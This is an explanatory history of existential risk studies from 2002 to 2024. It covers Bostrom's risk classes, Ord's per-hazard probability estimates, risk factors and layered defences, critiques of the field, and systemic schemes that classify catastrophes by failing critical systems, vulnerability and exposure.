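# How existential risk studies moved from lists of hazards toward systemic accounts of risk, 2002 to 2024

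## Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification and the 2008 book of hazard chapters

Existential risk studies is the academic field concerned with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most researchers in the field also study the wider category of global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm on a global scale. They often set the threshold for such harm at the death of 10% or more of humanity. According to *Democratising Risk*, the field aims to identify these risks, map their possible causes, understand what such calamities would mean ethically, and find ways to prevent them or limit the damage.

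A hazard is the event or process that does the damage, such as an eruption, a pathogen or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes the hazard more damaging. If a postman with brittle bones has to climb an icy front step with no handrail, the ice is the hazard, his bones and the missing handrail are vulnerabilities, and his exposure depends on how often he climbs the step. Either salting the ice or fitting a handrail would reduce the risk. Early writers in the field mostly studied hazards, but from the mid-2010s a growing number of researchers turned to vulnerabilities, asking why the world's interconnected systems would fail under stress.

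Before existential risk studies became a field, scientists tended to warn of one danger each. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides in *Silent Spring*, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others described a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) call this the "etiological approach", in which researchers start from a cause, trace a short chain from it to a catastrophe, and look for a link to cut. There were exceptions, such as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that combined population, pollution, food and resources in a single model of the world.

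### The grid and the four classes

Beard and Torres date the field, and a "first wave" of research, from *Existential Risks*, a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). The paper opens by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives a grid of six categories. Terminal covers irreversible crippling as well as death. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal existential risks, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

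Bostrom's third dimension of risk is probability, by which he meant the best subjective estimate available at the time. The first atomic test therefore carried an existential risk, because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have.

Bostrom's definition distinguishes existential risks from endurable ones mainly by whether the damage is permanent. A world war with conventional weapons, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years all count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable, but he also called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

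In this paper, Bostrom treats humanity's potential as above all the potential to become posthuman, a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. This hope is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. Beard and Torres see transhumanism as one of two motives behind the new field. The other is total utilitarianism, on which every additional life worth living makes the world better. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom put figures on this second motive, estimating that 10<sup>23</sup> biological humans per century could live in our supercluster of galaxies, or 10<sup>38</sup> minds if computer simulations of people count. He gives no such estimates in the 2002 paper, but he defines its four classes of risk in relation to the posthuman future.

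| Class | Outcome | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster | Eleven, from deliberate misuse of nanotechnology to runaway global warming |
| Crunches | Human life continues but never develops into posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static order that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
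| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | Takeover by an uploaded human mind; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime; something unforeseen |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value | Evolution that erodes our potential or core values; destruction by extraterrestrials; something unforeseen |

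In the whimper from evolution, digital minds can copy themselves at will and compete for resources. Those that use any resources for play, or for anything else humans value, fall behind those that devote everything to growth. Eventually, without any attack, little remains that a human would care about.

The classes sort outcomes, but the entries inside them are mostly hazards or scenarios, so the same cause can appear in more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and builds a poor sort of posthuman world. A stable world government is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity and a shriek if it rules after posthumanity is reached. Technological arrest is the oddest entry for readers who do not share the hope for a posthuman future, because it means that a peaceful world has suffered an existential disaster if its technology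 stalls before posthumanity.

Bostrom ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in the form of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that could consume or poison the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, followed by the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered pathogen, and an accident with nanotechnology. He ranked "something unforeseen" seventh, ahead of physics experiments gone wrong, natural disease, and asteroid or comet impact. Runaway warming came last, partly because he hoped technology would counteract it in time.

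Bostrom also named hazards that he had left out because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, including supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, air pollution and the loss of biodiversity.

The paper does discuss interactions. Bostrom observed that travel, trade in food and city life make a pandemic more likely, and that a nuclear war might bring down civilisation and leave the survivors exposed to extinction later. In his first example of a crunch, some other cataclysm destroys our technology, and the survivors cannot recover because earlier generations have used up the easily extracted coal, oil and ores. A later researcher would call that a hazard combined with a vulnerability. But Bostrom judged crunches, the class that left the most room for social collapse, much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point".

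### From a list to a probability

To estimate the chance of reaching a posthuman world, Bostrom described a "direct" method. Assign each way of failing a probability, add the probabilities up, and subtract the sum from one:

P(success) = 1 − (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>)

If there are three ways to fail, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, and no two can both happen, the chance of success would be 83%. This sum has no separate term for a condition that makes several failures more likely at once, such as hostility between great powers. Such a condition can affect the result only by changing the individual estimates.

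Bostrom also considered indirect arguments, such as those based on the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, the bias that comes from our having survived to ask the question, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the psychology of risk perception. Overall, he thought that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This figure is hard to interpret because he called it a subjective opinion and ranked the risks without publishing a probability for any of them, so readers cannot recalculate it.

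Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from the size of the stakes, which he named maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Because nobody can rule out extinction, it is the worst case for every act, and maximin would have us all enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok leaves room for other moral aims, but it makes existential risk the dominant concern for anyone acting on behalf of humankind as a whole.

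Some of Bostrom's advice addresses single entries on his list, such as funding the search for asteroids, appointing a watchdog for physics experiments and stockpiling antidotes. His proposal that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he called differential technological development, is not tied to a single entry, and it takes into account the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence, if it came early, could help build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

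### The 2008 volume

Six years later, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) covered a wider range of disasters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They counted a disaster as globally catastrophic if it caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, and as too small if it caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They deliberately left the threshold between these figures vague. Even 10 million deaths is far less than a tenth of humanity. The Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars all qualify, so researchers could now use historical evidence for part of the subject.

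The editors kept a version of the 2002 grid but grouped the book's hazard chapters by the origin of the risk rather than by bangs and whimpers. These chapters follow eight background chapters on topics such as cognitive bias and insurance. Three cover risks from nature (super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space). Five cover unintended consequences (climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse). The last five cover hostile acts (nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism). Beard and Torres cite this arrangement as a clear example of the etiological, or cause-based, approach.

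The 2008 book mostly proceeds hazard by hazard, but its editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, wrote in the introduction that the division of risks was "for convenience only". They used earthquakes as an example. Plate tectonics would shake the ground whether or not anyone lived there, but the number of deaths depends on where people have put their cities and how they have built them. If everyone lived in tents, the damage would be slight. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore called earthquake risk "a joint venture between Nature and Man". They classed pandemics as unintended consequences for a similar reason, since germs spread worldwide only after travel had connected the continents.

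Michael Rampino's chapter on super-eruptions is typical. It covers in turn what an eruption does to the atmosphere, the volcanic winter that follows, how often such eruptions occur and what one would do to civilisation. According to the editors' summary, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago lowered land temperatures by 5 to 15°C, and the human population may have fallen to around 4,000 at about that time. The editors called it perhaps the worst disaster ever to befall the species. Super-eruptions, which Bostrom had left off his 2002 list, seem to occur at least once every 50,000 years on average.

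Nobody can stop an eruption, so the remedy in that chapter is to store more than the world's two months' supply of grain. The grain would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, because all three would darken the sky. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave such shared mechanisms as one reason for studying the risks together. Another was that many kinds of disaster do much of their damage indirectly, by disrupting social order.

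### Two chapters about systems

Two contributions do not fit well in a catalogue of hazards. One is Yacov Haimes's chapter on systems-based risk analysis, which covers interdependent infrastructure and economic sectors, and ways of modelling a complex system from several perspectives at once, rather than a particular hazard. As Bostrom and Cirkovic summarise him, Haimes also argues that analysts rely too heavily on the expected value of a risk, which is its probability multiplied by its harm. For example, the certain loss of ten lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million have the same expected value, yet few governments would treat them alike. Haimes wants analysts to divide outcomes into ranges of severity and report the probability of each range separately. However, his tools come from systems engineering, and his chapter is part of the background material that precedes the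 chapters on hazards.

In the preprint of his chapter, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) comes much closer to what later researchers would call a systemic approach. He argued that modern economies need constant inputs from specialised systems such as power, water, food and transport, and that if one of them fails for long enough it can bring down the rest. He compared this to falling on a staircase, where one slip may cause another until a person has fallen dozens of steps. Trust can fail in the same way. If a judge who fears for his life takes a bribe, others may expect to get away with theft, and people may stop investing in things that could be stolen.

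He joined this to some statistics. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event's severity S exceeds a level s roughly follows a power law:

P(S > s) = ks<sup>−α</sup>

Here k is a constant, and a higher α means fewer large events for every small one. Most of the expected harm comes from the many small events if α is above one, and from the rare, very large events if it is below one. Hanson cited an α of 0.41 for deaths in war, which means that each doubling of severity raises the expected harm by about half, even though the larger events are rarer. Terrorist attacks have an α of 1.4, so most of their expected harm comes from the small ones.

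For earthquakes, α is about one when severity is measured by energy and 0.41 when it is measured by deaths, so deaths grow faster than energy. Hanson thought this might reflect social collapse, but conceded that it need not. A large earthquake may also simply reach more cities.

What happens at the far end of the curve depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, an event a little worse than the worst survivable one kills everybody, and Hanson's figures give a chance of about one in a thousand per year. If they differ a great deal, he let deaths D depend on severity S and total population T as follows:

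1/D = 1/S + 1/T

An event with a severity equal to the whole population then kills half of it, and the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone drops below one in three million. Near that extreme, in his illustration, only one in fifty of the people who live through the disruption itself survives the collapse that follows. He called the line on his graph for direct deaths speculative, and no data exist for disasters on this scale. The ratio is therefore an assumption, which shows what would follow if collapse mattered that much.

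He proposed building refuges, perhaps deep in a mine, and populating them with subsistence farmers and real hunter-gatherers, since a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy. A refuge would make humanity less vulnerable to a range of hazards at once, without reducing the hazards themselves. Bostrom and Cirkovic pointed out that the argument does not apply to a particle accelerator that destroys the planet, or to a superintelligence of the kind that leaves people either safe or doomed. They accepted that collapse is a major part of the danger from wars, plagues and earthquakes.

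Bostrom's next revision, the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, again classified risks by outcome. He replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the yardstick. Technological maturity is roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. Bangs became human extinction, meaning extinction before maturity, and crunches became permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Shrieks became flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a hopelessly defective form. Subsequent ruination covers cases where humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them. Bostrom also now divided stagnation into collapse without recovery, a plateau, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. None of these headings covers why a civilisation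 would collapse or fail to recover.

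## Toby Ord's "The Precipice" and its probability for each hazard

In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might end but published no probability for any of them. Ord (2020) did so in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, the odds of Russian roulette, and guessed that it was one in a hundred in the twentieth century.

Toby Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to existential risk. He had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Beard and Torres call the work that grew out of these ideas the field's "second wave". Effective altruists were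 used to comparing charities by how much good each pound does, and Ord's book lets them compare hazards in much the same way.

Ord defines existential risks as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". Unlike Bostrom, Ord leaves open what that potential consists of. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then work out what it wants in a "Long Reflection".

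### The estimates and their basis

Ord explained many of his figures in a March 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The table gives his estimates for the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | An even chance of AI more intelligent than humanity, then a one-in-five chance of losing control of the future |
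| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Somebody may design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | No known route from a war with current arsenals to extinction |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Scientists' models may miss something |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Humanity has survived them so far, though travel now spreads them faster |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | A 1 in 200 chance of an eruption, which people would probably survive |
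| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids near Earth |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | Includes unforeseen and other human-made risks |

The low figures for natural hazards have the firmest support, because our species has survived such hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. There is no comparable record for hazards that people have only recently created.

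The high figures rest much more on judgement. For AI, Ord multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses its potential. He had expected to show that the existential risk from climate change was negligible, but could not. His estimate of one in a thousand mainly allows for mechanisms nobody has thought of. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, because scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, nearly forty years after the first bombs.

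The total of one in six assumes that people will respond to the danger. If they mostly ignore it, Ord's estimate is one in three, and he wondered whether that should be the headline figure. The lower figure is therefore partly a forecast of how well the world will heed warnings, including his own. He meant the estimates for individual hazards only as orders of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also points out that Ord never quite specifies which catastrophes count as "unaligned AI", the hazard to which he gives the highest probability.

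In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four main estimates but gave no new numbers. He said he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far. He thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was close to expiry, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn.

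Ord found that some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI while others had lowered them. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord thought it bad that large technology companies had begun to race each other in AI, but good that governments had started to take the risk seriously.

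### Why put a number on each hazard?

Ord points out that a phrase such as "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. He told 80,000 Hours that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in words. Numbers also make it easier to locate a disagreement. Ord gives a 50% chance of very capable AI and an 80% chance that humanity would come through it safely, which makes the risk 10%. Somebody who accepts the first estimate but puts the second at 98% arrives at a risk of 1%, so the two can focus their argument on the second estimate.

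The estimates can also guide spending. Effective altruists commonly judge a problem by its importance, its neglectedness and its tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring). Ord measures the importance of a risk by its contribution to total existential risk. Where nobody knows which risks are more tractable, he recommends that the world divide its spending in proportion to those contributions. On his figures, AI would get about $60 of every $100, engineered pandemics about $20, and nuclear war and climate change 60 cents each.

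This spending rule relies heavily on the least certain numbers. Four effective altruists spent seven weeks on Ord's chapter about the risk landscape and wrote *A critique of The Precipice*, which objects that he hardly tries to estimate tractability. They suspect that engineering and regulation could reduce biological risks more predictably than anyone can yet reduce the risk from AI. They traced the rule to an article by the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, where they found it stated as a conjecture without a proof.

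### How risks combine

The same chapter takes up a problem that any list of probabilities raises, which is how to get from the entries to a total. Adding them up, as in Bostrom's direct method, is exact only if no two of the disasters can both happen. For independent risks, the total is:

P(total) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

Removing a very large risk can lower the total risk disproportionately. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%, so that the total is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, even though the larger risk is only nine times as likely. The effect is slight at the probabilities in Ord's table.

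Risks are often not independent, because the same condition can make several of them worse. Ord calls such a condition a risk factor and gives the example of war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity's potential directly but would make other catastrophes more likely. The opposite is a security factor, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as something that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. Better education might be an example.

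An invented example shows how much a risk factor can matter. Suppose a great-power war has a 25% chance of breaking out this century, and hazards A and B could each cause an existential catastrophe. War raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 25% for A and from 10% to 50% for B. Apart from the effect of war, A and B are independent.

| | Without war (75% chance) | With war (25% chance) | Average |
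|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Hazard B | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Either or both | 14.5% | 62.5% | 26.5% |

Preventing the war would lower the total from 26.5% to 14.5%, a cut of 12 points. Removing A would leave only B's 20%, a cut of 6.5 points, and removing B would leave only A's 10%, a cut of 16.5 points. Preventing the war would therefore reduce the risk nearly twice as much as eliminating A. A list of hazards would show A at 10% and B at 20% but would omit the war's 12 points. The three cuts add up to 35 points, more than the total risk, because preventing the war also prevents some of the catastrophes from A and B.

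Ord told 80,000 Hours that removing the possibility of great-power war would remove roughly a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, more than eight times the direct risk he assigns to nuclear war and climate change together. He also treated climate change as a risk factor, adding between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, mainly because it strains international relations and uses up governments' capacity to deal with other problems.

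Effective altruists tended to admire anyone who worked on asteroids and overlook people who worked on world peace, which Ord thought was a mistake. But he called the concept of risk factors "a dangerous observation" because almost any worthy cause affects some risk factor. People might therefore use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do, at the expense of neglected work on particular hazards.

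Ord was also doubtful about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together do what neither could do alone. If each has a chance of one in 100 and they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. He accepted that a correlation between them would change the result, but he had not found a convincing case where it made a large difference, and he invited others to look for one. In the invented example, the chance of both A and B is 3.5%, compared with the 2% that their averages would suggest if they were independent. Whether real risks are linked that strongly is an empirical question, and he acknowledged that few people had worked on it. By his account, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge rated climate change a much bigger existential risk than he did, largely because of risk factors and the possible collapse of civilisation.

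### Vulnerable worlds and layers of defence

Other Oxford researchers were looking past single hazards at about this time. In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing serious harm, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would welcome destruction.

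A black ball might be a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home, a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, or a technology that gives millions of people an incentive to do a little damage each. In every case the harm depends on the social order as well as the invention, so Bostrom considered stronger policing and global governance as remedies alongside restrictions on technology. His explanation therefore includes vulnerability, although each of his scenarios still starts with a dangerous technology.

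In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided the path to extinction into stages. A disaster has to begin, grow to a global scale, and then reach everyone. Prevention can stop it at the start, response can stop it from spreading, and resilience can keep some people alive after a global catastrophe. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that these defences fail:

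P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails) × P(resilience fails)

Each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier defences have failed. If the three probabilities for a pandemic were, hypothetically, 20%, 10% and 1%, the risk of extinction would be 0.02%. Halving any one of them halves the risk, which helps explain why the three researchers usually favour investing in all the layers. A risk factor that weakens several layers can increase the risk far more than its effect on any one layer suggests. For example, a war that doubled all three probabilities would make the risk eight times as high. The scheme applies to any hazard, and two of its three layers concern what happens after the hazard has struck.

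### Cremer and Kemp's attack

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp of CSER posted *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's main tradition. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. They include *The Precipice* in this tradition but consider Ord's version more moderate than Bostrom's.

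Cremer and Kemp object that the field mostly equates risk with hazard. A 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* calls such models "threat-based". Disaster researchers and the IPCC also consider vulnerability, exposure and the risks created by people's responses. One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might pose little direct threat. But if a war or a solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster. Each disaster would look less dangerous if listed separately.

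Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from risk factors as neatly as Ord does. Researchers call a risk direct when they can describe a scenario in which it kills everyone, and such scenarios are easiest to construct for technologies that do not yet exist. Climate change then ranks lower, in part because scientists know more about it. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a given event or process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. Ord asks a similar question about great-power war, but he uses the answer to supplement his table of hazards, whereas they would start from it.

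Cremer and Kemp's complaint about definitions also applies to Ord, even though he avoids Bostrom's talk of posthumans. Listing the threats to humanity's potential requires some idea of what that potential is, yet Ord postpones that question until after the threats have been dealt with. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp reply that someone who values freedom or equality above technology might disagree. They think a definition that seems neutral can hide its author's values, while Bostrom's at least made his visible. They propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are best. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, but under his definition the figure also includes collapse and dystopia.

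The last of these charges is technological determinism, the assumption that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. Researchers who assume this have little reason to ask how to keep people from being exposed to a technology, and can only try to get safe inventions built before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp observe that Ord considers AI the largest risk but recommends research on aligned AI rather than a halt. As a counterexample to determinism, they cite a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed such research. They are also wary of Bostrom's vulnerable world paper, because the policing and surveillance it contemplates could serve an authoritarian state. They grant that some readers take it as a thought experiment, but note that he published it in a policy journal and promoted its argument in a TED talk.

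Effective altruists have answers to some of these criticisms, and gave a few of them before the criticisms were published. Ord had told 80,000 Hours that his numbers were subjective and that readers need not feel compelled to accept them. He also argued that people of any outlook could see the loss of every cultural tradition as a disaster, without calculating the number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that this amounts to support for strong longtermism. The charge of determinism fits Ord's later views less well, since he suggested in *The Precipice Revisited* that governments might outlaw advanced AI agents.

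Effective altruists disagree about the value of Ord's estimates. *A critique of The Precipice* praised his treatment of combined risks and risk factors, but its four writers could not agree on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. They suggested first raising humanity's resilience to an acceptable level, by securing food, water and medicine and preserving knowledge, and only then using estimates to choose among particular hazards. They called this approach "brutal" because it concentrates on the survival of the species and accepts that many people may die.

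More recently, William MacAskill, who helped Ord launch effective altruism, and Guive Assadi rejected maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. In *Beyond existential risk* (2026), they argue that the rule assumes most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many lie in between, people could also improve the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

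## Classifying risk by the systems that fail, from 2018

Planetary boundaries, such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, are limits that environmental scientists set a safe distance short of dangerous thresholds in the Earth system. Baum and Handoh's *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014) proposed similar boundaries for human systems, with each one set according to the probability of crossing the threshold beyond it. Its example was phosphorus from fertiliser, which could eventually deplete the oceans of oxygen. However, Baum thought civilisation might survive the loss of seafood, as he wrote in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2014).

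In 2018 two groups, one in Cambridge and one in Copenhagen, published schemes that classify catastrophes by the systems that fail as well as by the hazards that strike them. Beard and Torres place this kind of work in the field's "third wave".

### Critical systems and how failure spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues at CSER, sets out the Cambridge scheme. It divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that a threat pushes past its safety boundary, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either.

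A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems include the climate, the cells and organs of the human body, ecosystems, and the networks that supply food, water and health care. They form a hierarchy in which higher systems depend on lower ones. Food supply, for example, depends on ecosystems, which depend on sunlight and the water cycle.

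The failure of a critical system in one region, such as a bad harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe. Avin and colleagues therefore consider separately how threats spread. Wind and ocean currents can carry dust or toxins, and air routes and the internet can carry other threats. Some threats, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies, copy themselves. A pathogen that travels by airliner spreads in two of these ways.

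The last part concerns people and institutions. Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident as a small-scale example, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* places eight scenarios, from an asteroid impact to weaponised AI, on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. It leaves out prevention failures because including them would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that begins with a laboratory escape and one that spreads because governments neglected veterinary surveillance affect the same systems but call for different policies. The grid therefore shows what would break and how the damage would spread, but leaves out most of the social explanation. Even so, the editors of the 2024 reprint credit the scheme with providing a framework for much of CSER's research.

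### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas presented the Copenhagen scheme at a CSER conference in 2016 and published it two years later as *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They borrowed its terms from disaster studies and wrote risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and exposure connects the two. Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, warns against plugging numbers into equations that multiply the three. The multiplication is meant to show simply that reducing any of them reduces the risk.

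Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food. For the rest they use the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. They class the lack of an asteroid defence programme as an omission, and the world's reliance on uniform fields of a few staple crops, which an engineered disease might destroy, as negligence. Their main example of intention is the American practice of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. Missiles with no chance of being launched would not deter anyone, so the military accepts some danger of an accident.

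The scheme also leads Liu and colleagues to a stronger claim about existential hazards, which they define as those that could cause extinction or permanent collapse by themselves. They argue that such a hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary, because a small shock, or a series of them, could start a cascade in a sufficiently vulnerable world. Historians of collapse have found that minor disturbances can destabilise societies that are already weak. Those collapses were limited in extent, but formerly separate civilisations have since merged into one, so the next collapse might be global. A trigger is still necessary, but it could be an event that nobody notices at the time, which is why Liu and colleagues call such an apocalypse "boring".

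This argument resembles Hanson's staircase, in which one slip leads to another, and it has a similar gap. The historical record supports the claim that small shocks can bring down weak societies. But people survived those collapses, so we cannot infer from them whether a global collapse would be permanent or would kill everyone. Liu and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is.

They also worry that if researchers removed one hazard after another, governments might think the world was safe while it remained just as fragile. They write that preventing nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later.

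### A volcanic eruption in both schemes

Neither paper follows a super-eruption all the way through its scheme, but both include one among their examples. The table fills in the rest.

| Part of the scheme | What it identifies in an eruption | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system (Avin and colleagues) | Food production, because particles in the air block sunlight | Develop foods that do not need sunlight |
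| Spread (Avin and colleagues) | The atmosphere, which carries the particles everywhere | Plan for many regions to lose harvests at once, when imports may not be available |
| Failure to prevent or mitigate (Avin and colleagues) | Short-term thinking, and disputes over who should pay | Agree in advance how countries will share the burden |
| Vulnerability (Liu and colleagues) | No global warning system, too little public money for alternative foods and refuges, and public distrust of authorities | Monitor volcanoes, fund the research, and build trust before a disaster |
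| Exposure (Liu and colleagues) | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes | Nothing, with present technology |

A list of hazards such as Ord's gives the eruption a single entry, with a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which makes it look like a minor problem for volcanologists. The Cambridge grid puts it beside asteroid impacts and nuclear war, since all three could darken the sky. A food programme that looks too expensive as a defence against volcanoes alone might be worthwhile as a defence against all three. The Copenhagen scheme draws attention to governments' failure to fund such a programme and the public's reluctance to follow official advice, which are problems for lawyers and political scientists.

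This approach differs from earlier work only in degree. Rampino's 2008 chapter had already recommended storing grain, and the book's editors had noticed that the grain would also help after other disasters. Avin and colleagues turned that observation into a method for finding such overlaps. They used it to identify other shared problems, such as how to keep critical digital systems running after an error or an attack, and how society would function if people had to avoid one another during a pandemic.

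### Sexy and unsexy risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who was then a doctoral student at University College London, proposed a reason why researchers had concentrated on some dangers and neglected others. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019) divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. According to Cooke's summary, a sexy risk, such as an asteroid strike or hostile AI, belongs to a recognised discipline, strikes suddenly and involves technology as the cause or the cure. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, builds up gradually and results mainly from human behaviour. People also get used to it, because each generation takes a somewhat worse world as normal.

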